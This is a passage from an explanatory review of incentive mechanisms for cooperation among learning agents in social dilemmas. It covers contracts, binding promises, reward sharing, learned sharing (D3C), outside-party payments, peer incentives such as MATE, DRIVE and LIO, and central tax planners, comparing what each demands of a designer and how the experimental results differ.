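The theorem guarantees high welfare but an unequal division of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the agents earn 6 in total if they cooperate and 1 each if they don't sign. The proposer can add a signing payment of 2 to the contract, which leaves the proposer with 5 and its partner with 1. The partner gets none of the gain but is no worse off than if it had refused. The lever-puller in LIO's asymmetric Escape Room had no such protection and ended up with a loss. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care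 about fairness could limit the size of transfers, though this may reduce welfare.

The theorem holds when the same agent makes every proposal but fails when agents take turns, even though taking turns might seem fairer. With turns, an agent can use its own contract to steer the game into a state where it would do well by refusing the next proposal. This improves its bargaining position even if it reduces social welfare.

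### Why separate promises can fail

In a contract, both agents accept one set of terms. In Jackson and Wilkie (2005), *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, each agent instead makes its own binding promises of payment before play. A promise can depend on what everyone does, and the recipient cannot refuse it. The outcome is not always efficient, even though the agents know the whole game and making promises costs nothing.

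The problem with two agents is that each can undo the other's promises. If agent 2 promises to pay agent 1 for some combination of actions, agent 1 can promise to return the payment. Agent 1 can therefore recreate the game in which agent 2 promised nothing, and then add promises of its own. So in any stable pair of promises, each agent gets at least as much as it could secure if it alone made promises.

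If only one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes promises, it would defect and pay its partner slightly more than the partner's fear, P − S, to cooperate. It would earn almost T − (P − S), compared with R from mutual cooperation. The agent therefore prefers to exploit its partner if greed, T − R, is larger than fear.

Fixed promises can support mutual cooperation in a symmetric two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when greed does not exceed fear. In that case, each agent promises to pay the other an amount equal to its greed if it defects while the other cooperates, and neither can do better with different promises.

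The payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 are on the boundary, with greed and fear both at 1. If the temptation payoff rises from 4 to 5, each agent can secure almost 4 by paying its partner to cooperate while it defects. Together they can earn at most 6, so no fixed pair of promises satisfies both. A single contract that makes a defector pay 2.5 still solves this game, because cooperation then dominates and neither agent can add a promise of its own after signing.

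The result changes with three or more agents, where promises of payment can preserve any equilibrium of the original game in deterministic policies. Suppose every agent promises to pay each of the others a large sum if it departs from an agreed action. Agent 1 can return whatever agent 2 would pay it, but agent 2 would still owe agent 3. To make agent 2 depart, agent 1 would have to cover that sum itself.

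Binding promises can eliminate bad equilibria. In the two-agent Stag Hunt, an agent can promise its partner slightly more than 7 if the partner hunts alone, which makes hunting safe for the partner. The promising agent then hunts too and pays nothing, so mutual foraging is no longer an equilibrium. With three agents, however, promises can lock everyone into foraging. Promises alone also don't create cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that expects the others to be locked into cooperating would rather promise nothing and defect.

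The order of the promises also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can sustain more of a certain type of efficiency when they take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

### Learning to propose and accept contracts

The theorem assumes that agents already know how they would all behave under each contract. Learners must discover this through training, and early on they play badly under every contract. In Cleanup, offering a payment for cleaning doesn't benefit the proposer until another agent has learned to clean in return. The proposer may abandon a good contract after a few poor results, and the agents then get no more practice with it.

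Christoffersen and colleagues respond with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), which separates the two tasks:

1. The trainer puts randomly chosen contracts into force, and the agents learn how to play under each of them. This phase takes up about nine tenths of training.
2. The trainer freezes the agents' behaviour in the game. They now learn only which contracts to propose and which to accept. To help the proposer explore, only two randomly chosen agents at a time decide whether a contract passes.

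Each agent still maximises its own reward, but the first phase requires a central trainer that can impose contracts the agents have not accepted. Agents belonging to different owners would have to agree to this training schedule beforehand.

The researchers also wrote most of each contract by hand, leaving the agents to choose a single number, such as the payment for each piece of waste removed. They compared contracts with selfish training, with gifting, and with joint training, in which one controller chooses every agent's action. They tested groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs per setting.

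| Environment | What the contract sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Payment for defecting | Contracts reached the best total in all three group sizes |
| Public Goods | Payment for each unit not invested | Ordinary training on contracts did better than MOCA, especially in larger groups |
| Harvest | Payment for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby | MOCA at least matched joint training with four and eight agents, but selfish training did best with two |
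| Cleanup | Payment for each piece of waste removed | Ordinary training fell behind with four and eight agents, while MOCA did better than joint training |
| Emergency Merge | Payment from an ambulance to cars that stay behind it | Both kinds of contract training did about as well as joint training and better than selfish training |

In Public Goods, each agent invests up to 1, and the group shares 1.2 times the total equally. With eight agents, an investor gets back only 0.15 per unit invested, so the contract must charge an agent more than 0.85 for each unit the agent holds back. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that MOCA did worse here because investing everything is easy to learn. Agents trained in the ordinary way probably respond well to good contracts early on, and concentrating on those contracts helps.

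The result for two agents in Harvest is weak evidence about contracts. The map was large enough for the agents to stay out of each other's way, so they hardly faced a dilemma.

Joint training is also an imperfect benchmark for the highest possible welfare, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents and the controller often failed to find the best policy. Agents can therefore do better than joint training without reaching that maximum.

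In the larger Prisoner's Dilemmas, the total reward doesn't show clearly whether everyone cooperated. In the eight-agent version, each agent gets 8 if all cooperate. If only some cooperate, each defector gets 9 and each cooperator gets 0. A group with one cooperator and seven defectors earns 63 in total, almost the same as the 64 from full cooperation. This outcome is also an equilibrium under most of the available contracts, because the lone cooperator would have to pay if it defected, and each defector would lose more by switching than it pays under the contract. The two-agent game is a better test, since one defector reduces the total from 4 to 3.

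### Sharing a fixed proportion of reward

A contract that depends on actions has to define good and bad behaviour. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) avoid this by having agents share what they earn, however they earn it. In their "reward exchange", each of n agents keeps a proportion s of its extrinsic reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i ends up with

rᵢ′ = s × rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × Σ rⱼ

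where the sum runs over the other agents j. With two agents, this is the same formula as Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial reward with w = 1 − s. However, the agents actually pay one another here, and they agree to do so in advance.

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest proportion that agents can keep while still making cooperation the better choice whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3. The agent bears s of the cost and receives 1 − s of its partner's gain, so it is better off cooperating if

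3(1 − s) > s

which holds when s is below 3/4. At exactly 3/4, the agent is indifferent, so in practice the agents have to share slightly more than a quarter.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each does not change s*. MATE's fixed token lacks this property, as the experiments with changing rewards showed.

Under Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, s* is never lower than 1/n. If every agent keeps 1/n of its own reward, it also receives 1/n of everyone else's, so all of them maximise the group's average reward. The definition requires each agent's cooperation to raise social welfare whatever the others do, so cooperating is then always better for each agent.

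The risky Stag Hunt from earlier doesn't meet this requirement. Hunting beside a forager lowers the total reward from 2 to −5, and no equal sharing of rewards can make that worthwhile. A contract based on actions can solve this by making a forager pay 8 to a partner that hunts. A lone hunter then ends up with 2 instead of −6, while each agent still gets 1 from mutual foraging, so hunting is the better choice whatever the partner does.

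Agents also don't always have an incentive to share rewards. In Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate can earn more by defecting than by signing a sharing agreement. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that in such a game, no sharing agreement can be rational for every belief an agent might hold.

### Finding the smallest unequal shares

With equal sharing, agents in large groups must give away much of their reward if each agent affects only a few others. Willis and colleagues show this with extensions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and divides a gain of 3 equally among all the other agents. In another, the agents form a ring, and the whole gain goes to one neighbour.

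With equal sharing, the self-interest level is 3/(n + 2) in both games. In the ring, an agent can keep more of its reward by sharing only with the agent whose cooperation benefits it. The table shows the largest proportion each agent can keep.

| Number of agents | Equal sharing in either game | Best unequal sharing, gain spread over everyone | Best unequal sharing, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
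| 3 | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 75% |

When the gain from cooperation is spread over everyone, each agent receives too little from any one cooperator to offer that cooperator much in return. Unequal shares can reduce the number of transfers in this game but can't increase the proportion of reward that agents keep. If agents affect everyone but affect those further away less, they can share with only their two nearest neighbours and still keep at least 3/7 of their reward in very large groups.

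For other games, Willis and colleagues calculate the smallest shares with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. Let tᵢⱼ be the proportion of agent i's reward that goes to agent j. The program maximises z subject to these conditions:

- Every agent keeps at least z of its own reward.
- Each proportion lies between 0 and 1, and each agent's proportions add up to 1.
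- For every combination of the other agents' actions, no agent gains by defecting after the transfers.

The resulting z is the general self-interest level. In one three-agent game with irregular payoffs, each agent could keep 36% of its reward under equal sharing and 49% under the shares the program found.

The last condition produces n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints, or 12 for three agents and more than a million for seventeen. On a laptop, one test game took 0.02 seconds with eight agents and 86 seconds with seventeen. The time roughly tripled with each extra agent, and at that rate thirty agents would take over four years.

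Minimal transfers don't determine who should benefit. In an unequal Prisoner's Dilemma where one agent's rewards are three times as large as the other's, one solution leaves the first agent with a surplus. Keeping the surplus would tempt that agent to defect, so it has to give it to its partner, and they end up with equal rewards. Willis and colleagues suggest that the agents could instead send any surplus to a "lawyer", which would distribute it by an agreed formula among those that cooperated.

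### Measuring self-interest in larger environments

The linear program needs a complete payoff table, which Harvest and Cleanup don't have. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the level by training independent learners with separate policies. They first trained one agent alone and gradually added others, without reward exchange. In Harvest, welfare collapsed once the group reached five to seven agents. They then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in steps, continuing training from the selfish policies. They took s* to be the highest value of s at which the group's reward was not significantly worse than the best they measured.

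The table shows the average group reward over five runs with seven agents.

| Proportion kept | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | Not reported |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | Not reported | 4,313 |

They estimate that s* lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. Both ranges are about twice the lower bound of 1/7, or 0.14. At 0.29, an agent still weights its own reward about 2.5 times as heavily as each other agent's.

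The difference between the two games is uncertain. In Cleanup, the test rejected 0.29 because the p-value of 0.06 was below the researchers' cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, Cleanup would have had the same estimate as Harvest.

Reward exchange changed the agents' behaviour as well as their rewards. In one Cleanup group, before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode but left as soon as apples appeared. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full-time, collecting no apples and earning all its reward from the others' shares.

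The estimate also depends on the learners' starting policies. When Willis and colleagues continued training from policies learned alone, without first letting the group become selfish, agents learned to cooperate even with a proportion slightly above s*, though more slowly. Groups trained at s* did best, ahead of those that shared everything equally. The researchers suggest that keeping more of its own reward helps each agent detect the effect of its own actions.

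Mixing selfish and cooperative policies tested whether each game was a dilemma. In this version of Harvest, a selfish policy earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many other agents cooperated, which supports the view that Harvest is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, is not a dilemma by their definition. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 divided among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. Even a selfish agent therefore gains from eating green ones, because it gets a share of the reward when others eat the new ones. Agents that started in the full group didn't discover this delayed benefit and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that trained in gradually larger groups did learn it, and reward exchange then brought no improvement, because the problem had been learning and not incentives.

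### Agents that learn how much to share

Either measure of self-interest gives agents a proportion they can agree on before they start. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) lets each agent adjust its own shares during training, without a central designer. The method works with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each agent divides its loss among itself and the others in proportions that sum to 1, so the total loss doesn't change. An agent that receives part of another's loss then has a reason to reduce that loss.

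The aim is to lower the "price of anarchy", which is the total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with losses of 1 each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection, this ratio is 4/2 = 2. It falls to 1 if the agents share enough for cooperation to dominate.

Calculating the price of anarchy is impractical in most games, because it requires both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome. Gemp and colleagues instead consider only the policies between the agents' current ones and their next update. They derive an upper limit on the price of anarchy in this small region that each agent can estimate for itself. Leaving out a constant, agent i's limit rises above 1 in proportion to

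max(0, [dfᵢ/dt + ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖²]/fᵢ)

where fᵢ is its loss after sharing, dfᵢ/dt is how fast that loss changes as everyone learns, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to its own policy. The agent's own update lowers its loss at a rate of ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖². Adding that back leaves the change that the other agents' learning causes. The limit therefore rises when the others are learning to do things that harm the agent.

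This calculation requires differentiating through the other agents' losses, which reinforcement learners usually can't do. In the version for reinforcement learners, an agent makes a small random change to its shares and keeps it for a random number of training steps. If its loss rises over that period, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it restores its earlier shares. Gemp and colleagues compare this with Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that keeps an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

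Agents start by keeping their whole loss, and a penalty discourages them from moving far from this starting point. Gemp and colleagues report improvements for individual agents and for the group in a traffic network, a Prisoner's Dilemma and several larger environments. Their method guarantees only budget balance and aims to approximate efficiency, voluntary participation and equilibrium. They cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that no mechanism can always achieve all four. That theorem concerns agents with private information about what they value, so it doesn't contradict the contracting theorem, which assumes that every agent knows the whole game.

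Willis and colleagues object that the penalty for sharing can stop D3C before it reaches the highest social welfare, and they note that D3C fell short of fully cooperative policies in its larger test environments. Even a price of anarchy of 1 may not be enough. If two agents each earn 1 for choosing the same action and nothing otherwise, both matching outcomes are optimal, but the agents still have to settle on one.

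Like DRIVE, D3C doesn't bind anyone, so an owner could change the rule for its own agent. A signed agreement to share a fixed proportion of rewards would prevent this, but someone would have to work out the proportion and then enforce the agreement.

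## What must the designer know, control and pay for under each approach?

Agreements to share reward need someone to work out the terms and enforce them. Every other scheme also needs someone to choose its terms, build it into the agents or their environment, and supply or collect the reward. These demands are easiest to compare by applying each scheme to the same Prisoner's Dilemma.

### One game under every scheme

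With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent loses 1 by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The table shows how much an agent gains by cooperating instead of defecting under each scheme. Cooperation dominates when this gain is above zero both against a partner that cooperates and against one that defects.

| Scheme | Gain if the partner cooperates | Gain if the partner defects | Cooperation dominates if | Exactly at the limit |
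|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | −1 | −1 | Never | No limit |
| Bonus b for cooperating | b − 1 | b − 1 | b > 1 | Indifferent |
| Fine f for defecting | f − 1 | f − 1 | f > 1 | Indifferent |
| Contract: a defector pays the other agent c | c − 1 | c − 1 | c > 1 | Indifferent |
| Reward sharing: each agent keeps a share s | 3 − 4s | 3 − 4s | s < 3/4 | Indifferent |
| MATE with a token of x | 3x − 1 | x − 1 | x > 1 | Indifferent only if the partner defects |
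| DRIVE | 3 | 3 | Always | No number to choose |
| Guilt penalty β | 4β − 1 | −1 | Never | At β = 1/4, indifferent if the partner cooperates |
| One-shot gifts | −1 | −1 | Never | No limit |

At each limit, an agent earns the same from both actions, so a learner has no reason to settle on either. A designer should therefore go slightly beyond it. LIO's learned payments work like the bonus, with b as the payment for cooperating minus the payment for defecting. The values for MATE and DRIVE come from the simplified matrices of Altmann and colleagues, and DRIVE's gain of 3 assumes that one agent exploits the other constantly.

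Schemes with the same limit can cost very different amounts. A bonus slightly above 1 costs slightly more than 2 in every round of mutual cooperation. With a fine or a contract of the same size, nobody pays anything while both agents cooperate. Under reward sharing at the limit, each agent hands over 0.75 of its reward of 3 and gets 0.75 back. MATE adds slightly more than 4 per round to the rewards the two agents learn from, and DRIVE adds nothing.

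Playing for a known number of rounds doesn't let the agents keep more than 3/4. The last round is the one-shot game again, so they need the same shares to cooperate in it. Willis and colleagues apply this reasoning to each earlier round in turn.

### What an outside party can achieve with promises

Some designers have no authority over the agents. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outside party that can influence agents only by promising payments that depend on their actions. It can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. The party must see the agents' actions, and the agents must believe that it will pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume nothing about the agents' reasoning except that they avoid dominated actions, which are never better than a particular alternative and sometimes worse.

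A promise of payment can change behaviour even if the party making it never has to pay. In one example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent that has a provider to itself gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much.

To get the agents to choose different providers, the party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast provider is now the dominant strategy for agent 1, which gets 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 also chooses it, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 chooses the slow one. Choosing the slow provider is likewise dominant for agent 2. The agents therefore choose different providers, and the party pays nothing.

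This costs nothing because the target was already an equilibrium. In general, the price of making a target outcome z dominant is

k(z) = Σ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

where Uᵢ is agent i's payoff, z₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' target actions, and the maximum runs over all of agent i's actions xᵢ. The price is the most that each agent could gain by deviating alone, added up over the agents. It is zero exactly when z is an equilibrium in deterministic policies.

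Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, because each agent could gain 4 − 3 = 1 by defecting. The party promises each agent 1 for cooperating with a cooperator and slightly more than 1 for cooperating with a defector. Once both cooperate, it pays them 1 each, or 2 per round.

Greed therefore determines how much the party actually pays, while fear affects only the size of a promised payment that it never has to make. In the risky Stag Hunt, greed is negative, so the party pays nothing to secure mutual hunting, although it must promise slightly more than 7 to an agent that hunts alone.

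If the party pays exactly 2 and agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1 gets 4 from either action, so it could defect forever without regret. Agent 2 would still prefer to cooperate, because the party pays it slightly more than 1 for cooperating with a defector. Zhang and colleagues break such ties by adding a small bonus for the target action, so the party would have to pay slightly more than 2.

Spending 2 raises social welfare from 2 to 6, so the offer is worthwhile if the party values each unit of the agents' reward at more than half a unit of its own money.

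Giving everyone a share of the group's success would cost more than targeted promises. Willis and colleagues compare their own measure with Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, which is the smallest fraction of social welfare that each agent must receive, on top of its own payoff, to make the best outcome an equilibrium. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, that fraction is 1/2, because an agent facing a cooperator then gets 3 + 3 by cooperating and 4 + 2 by defecting. If an outside party paid the extra reward, it would cost 6 per round, three times as much as targeted promises.

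### Where promises fail

To use the price formula, the party must know the agents' payoffs. If it wants the same action whatever those payoffs are, it can make up for not knowing them by overpaying. For example, if greed could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, promising each cooperator slightly more than 2 would always be enough, but usually more than necessary.

Payments can't secure the right action if that action depends on something only the agent knows. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which an agent privately learns which of two games it is playing. In the first, "up" earns it 0 and "down" earns 7 against a particular action by the other agent. In the second, "up" earns 5 and "down" earns 4. The party offering the payments wants "up" in the first game and "down" in the second, but sees only the action. It would have to pay at least 7 more for "up" than for "down" and also at least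 1 more for "down" than for "up", which is impossible with any budget.

Repeated play raises a similar problem. Two Grim Trigger agents can be in equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the price formula gives that outcome a cost of zero. But the promises would have to depend on the agents' complete strategies, and a party that sees only moves can't distinguish two Grim Trigger agents from two that always cooperate, because both pairs make the same moves. Monderer and Tennenholtz discuss a system administrator who can read the algorithms that users submit but can't alter them. That administrator could distinguish the two pairs, but most outside parties couldn't.

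Unused promises also carry risks. If both agents in the provider example choose the fast provider, agent 1 gets 13 and agent 2 gets 3. Together they get 16, compared with 10 if they choose different providers, so they could agree to collect the payment and split it. A malfunctioning agent could trigger a payment that the party never expected to make. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave both collusion and failures to future work.

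They also leave open what happens when several parties want different outcomes. A hostile party could secure the worse equilibrium of the Stag Hunt as cheaply as a helpful one could secure the better one. If it promises slightly more than 1 to any agent that forages while its partner hunts, foraging becomes dominant, so both agents forage and the party never has to pay.

### Five requirements

For each approach, the table shows what someone must observe and modify, who funds and enforces the incentive, and whether an agent can decline it.

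| Approach | Must observe | Must modify | Who funds it | Who enforces it | Can an agent decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward formula | The rewards or states in the formula | Training rewards | Nobody | Whoever runs the training | No |
| Planning agent | Actions, plus policies or estimates of them | Training rewards | The designer, or the agents if budget-balanced | The designer | No |
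| Outside promises | Actions | Nothing, if agents value the payment | The outside party | The party, by keeping its word | Yes, by giving up the payment |
| Gifting | Only what the agents see | Available actions and rewards | The giver or the environment | The environment | A giver can, a recipient can't |
| LIO | Other agents' actions, rewards and policies, or estimates of them | Learning algorithms and rewards | Nobody, apart from a weighted cost in the giver's training | The training code | A recipient can't |
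| MATE and DRIVE | Own reward and value estimate, plus messages | Training rewards and communication | Nobody in MATE, mostly other agents in DRIVE | Nobody | Only by breaking the rule |
| Contract on actions | The states and actions it names | Available actions and rewards | The agents | Whoever collects the transfers | Yes, before signing |
| Reward shares | Every agent's reward | Rewards | The agents | Whoever collects the transfers | Yes, before signing |

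The first table applies only when observation is perfect. If a monitor catches only half of all defections, the fine must exceed 2 for a defector to lose more than 1 on average. If the monitor catches 90% of defectors but also fines 10% of cooperators, the fine must exceed 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25, and two agents that always cooperate each lose about 0.125 per round to false alarms.

Reward sharing doesn't require anyone to judge actions, but someone must check what each agent earned. To make cooperation dominant, the agents have to hand over more than a quarter of their reward if they declare all of it, but more than half of what they declare if every agent can hide half.

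Payments between agents also need a currency that all agents value equally, which Willis and colleagues call transferable utility. If an agent values a unit of payment at half a unit of its own reward, the bonus in the first table must exceed 2. A designer who edits the training signal doesn't face this problem, because the edit directly changes the reward the agent learns from.

In the simulations of Christoffersen and colleagues, an accepted contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so they cannot break it. Outside a simulation, something has to enforce the payments. Willis and colleagues suggest courts, reputation and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed transfers automatically. Agents could also submit programs to act for them, and inspect one another's programs before play.

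An exchange rule has no such enforcement. Zhang and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research on steering agents that it is unrealistic to expect every agent to follow a prescribed protocol against its own interests.

The right to refuse protects agents but makes agreement harder in large groups. Under Christoffersen and colleagues' rules, a single refusal blocks a contract. If each agent independently accepts a good offer 95% of the time, all the agents in a group of twenty will accept it about 36% of the time, and in a group of a hundred, less than 1%.

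### Do peer incentives remove the designer?

Altmann and colleagues describe DRIVE as "completely decentralized". This is accurate for the exchange itself, in which agents deal directly with their neighbours and no central controller sets the incentives. But the researchers designed the rule that agents follow, which is to send their current rewards, compare them with averages over an epoch and use the lowest response. They also defined who counts as a neighbour in each environment. DRIVE removes the need to choose an incentive size, but someone still has to install the same rule in every agent and synchronize their messages.

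With MATE, the designer also chooses the token, which Kölle and colleagues kept fixed and identical for all agents. MATE's test needs an estimate of each state's value. Q-learning estimates only the value of each action in a state, so Kölle and colleagues derived the state's value from the action values. An owner whose agent uses a different learning algorithm might need a similar change. MEDIATE lets agents adjust their tokens, but they use a formula that Altmann and colleagues wrote.

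Gifting gives agents more freedom during play, but a designer still has to add the gift action. Lupu and Precup chose the size of the gifts, the range of the beam and who would lose reward when a gift was made.

Agents can refuse a contract, but Christoffersen and colleagues decided what terms it could contain. They capped the charge for over-harvesting in Harvest at 10 per apple, and the payment for cleaning in Cleanup at 0.2 per piece of waste. Such limits can determine whether cooperation is possible. For example, if a designer capped the charge for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma at 0.9, no allowed contract could make cooperation the dominant strategy.

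Under peer mechanisms, the designer's work therefore comes before training. The designer sets how agents can influence one another, and the agents then make some or all of the decisions during play. They decide the most under gifting and contracts, where they choose whether to give or sign. Under an exchange rule, a fixed formula determines every incentive.

### When decentralisation matters

Decentralisation matters most when different people own the agents. A central designer may then be unable to change the agents' training rewards or learn how the agents work. Baumann and colleagues point out that agents in adversarial settings may have an incentive to conceal their inner workings. A contract requires less access, because each owner can check whether signing would benefit its agent, and the enforcer needs to see only the events that trigger a transfer.

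Private rewards are harder to accommodate, and peer mechanisms differ in how much they reveal. A MATE message reveals only whether the sender is doing at least as well as it expected. A DRIVE request contains the sender's actual reward, and the sender can work out its neighbour's average reward by adding its own reward to the difference it gets back. If it sends 4 and receives −3, the neighbour has been averaging 1. DRIVE therefore needs no central record of rewards, but it doesn't keep them private. A contract on actions can work without reward reports if the agents know enough about their own payoffs to decide whether to sign.

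The main advantage of peer incentives in large populations is that agents can deal with a few neighbours instead of everyone. A DRIVE agent handles at most 4(n − 1) messages per step in a group of n, and this number doesn't grow with the population if each agent has a fixed number of neighbours. An outside party that promises payments to the agents, however, must pay more as their number grows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Christoffersen and colleagues, each agent gains 1 by defecting from full cooperation, so an outside party that can't fine anyone must pay 2 per round with two agents and 8 with eight.

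Local exchange can also work when some agents ignore the rule. Altmann and colleagues find that DRIVE can penalise defectors as long as the agents that follow it form a dominating set, meaning every other agent has at least one of them as a neighbour. Twelve agents in a ring need only four compliant agents, evenly spaced. Six compliant agents next to each other would not be enough, because four of the other six would have no compliant neighbour. The guarantee also assumes defectors send the requests that expose them.

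### When one organisation trains every agent

If one organisation trains all the agents, most of these reasons for decentralisation no longer apply. The organisation already has access to the agents' rewards and policies, doesn't need their consent, and can add a bonus of 1.5 to the training signal without spending money. The simplest option is to give each agent the group's total reward.

An unequal division of reward may not matter either. Under Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the agent that proposes a contract can keep the whole gain. They consider this unfair in some settings but of no concern for a fleet of robots that needs to coordinate its locations. Someone who owns the whole fleet cares about the total reward and has little reason to make the robots bargain over it.

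Central authority is especially useful when agents need to take different roles. Willis and colleagues give an example with three agents in which social welfare is highest when exactly two cooperate. Making one of those outcomes dominant requires unequal reward shares, because equal sharing treats all three agents alike. The agents must then first agree on which of them will defect, and at least one agent can keep no more than 3/11 of its own reward. An organisation that controls all three could assign the roles itself.

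An organisation that controls the agents' rewards must still decide which behaviour to reward. In Harvest, it would have to define over-harvesting or train the agents on their total reward, which gives each agent a weak signal about its own actions. An exchange rule can also be useful if the agents keep learning after deployment, when they may be able to reach one another but not a central server. The organisation can install the rule in every agent before release, which avoids the problem of owners switching it off to gain an advantage.

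Many systems fall between these two cases. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention a network manager who can't simply change the communication protocols that agents use. Such a manager might be able to observe traffic and offer payments but not control how the agents learn. If the manager can also charge for using the network, fines become possible, and cooperation in a game like this Prisoner's Dilemma no longer has to cost 2 per round.

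## Which approach works better when the agents learn independently?

Few experiments answer this question directly, because few test a learned central designer and a peer incentive on the same task with the same independent learners. Researchers who work on peer incentives often leave such designers out. Altmann and colleagues, for example, exclude them because these methods assume global information or central coordination. The only central method they tested was inequity aversion, which did worse than peer incentives but probably had badly chosen coefficients. LIO, a peer incentive method, also did better than a guilt penalty in two-agent Cleanup. Both results favour peer incentives, but only in comparison with a fixed formula.

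### A tax planner against LIO

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, compared a planning agent with LIO in Escape Room and Cleanup. Their planner works like a tax authority. At each step it sees the full state and every agent's action, and sets a tax rate θᵢ and a share of the revenue δᵢ for each agent. Agent i's reward then changes by

−θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σ θⱼrⱼ

where the sum runs over all the agents. In the two-agent Escape Room, the planner could take 30% of the 10 that one agent earns at the door and give it all to the agent at the lever. They would end up with 7 and 2 instead of 10 and −1. A penalty in the planner's objective discourages it from paying out more or less than it collects.

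The method is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing people for the harm they do to others. Hua and colleagues base the ideal tax on how far the group's return falls when one agent departs from the best joint behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting against a cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 4. A tax of 2 cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The published equation adds this amount to the agent's reward instead of subtracting it, which would raise the defector's payoff to 6. This is presumably a sign error, and it shouldn't affect the experiments, where the planner learns the rates directly.

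The researchers tested Escape Room with two agents, where one was needed at the lever, and with three agents, where two were needed. The planner's agents quickly reached the best possible totals and opened the door in a single step. LIO and its decentralised version came close to the same totals but fluctuated more.

The planner's success is surprising because it learns by an ordinary policy gradient with social welfare as its reward, and Yang and colleagues found that this kind of planner failed in seven of eight Escape Room runs. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the planner's success needs to be replicated independently.

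The gap was wider in two-agent Cleanup. LIO's original test had fixed the direction agents faced, but Hua and colleagues let them turn. On maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 cells, the planner's agents came close to the best possible welfare, while LIO failed to learn efficient behaviour. LIO was still unstable when the researchers restored the fixed direction.

However, learners without incentives also came close to the best result on the smaller map. LIO did worse than these learners, which suggests that it was poorly suited to this version of the game. The result is weaker evidence about whether central incentives are better than peer incentives in general.

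Hua and colleagues also trained five agents on an 18 × 25 map where apples grew back much more slowly. In one episode, one agent only cleaned, two only harvested, and two did both. The planner taxed the harvesters heavily and gave the full-time cleaner a large allowance. The researchers did not test LIO in this setting, so they compared central and peer incentives with at most three agents in Escape Room and two in Cleanup.

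### Why scores from separate papers can't be ranked

Few direct comparisons exist, and comparing scores across papers can mislead because papers may calculate them differently. In Escape Room with five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the best score is 28 in *IQ-Flow* but about 26 in Yang and colleagues' work. The agents behave identically in both cases, but Yang and colleagues subtract the rewards the planner gives the agents from the total. With ten agents, the same difference in scoring gives 45 and about 40.

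A method's results can also depend on who implements it. Yang and colleagues reported that their planner, MetaGrad, reached the optimum in a game with ten agents. In the *IQ-Flow* experiments, a new implementation of MetaGrad did about as badly in that game as agents without incentives.

The dilemma does not appear in every experiment. Three sets of experiments used a 7 × 7 version of Cleanup with two agents, and the agents needed help to cooperate in some but not in others.

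| Experiment | Agents without incentives | Agents with learned incentives |
|---|---|---|
| LIO's original test | Competed for the apples | LIO approached a centralised learner |
| *IQ-Flow* | Did poorly | MetaGrad came close to agents with a shared reward, and IQ-Flow matched them |
| Hua and colleagues | Came close to the best result | The tax planner came close to the best result, and LIO did badly |

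The methods also differ in whether they add reward and in how much the agents know about one another, and either difference could explain a higher score.

*IQ-Flow* includes one useful comparison between central methods. The researchers trained a planner in two-agent Cleanup, froze its incentives and then started new independent learners. These agents learned much faster than agents given a shared reward and reached a higher return.

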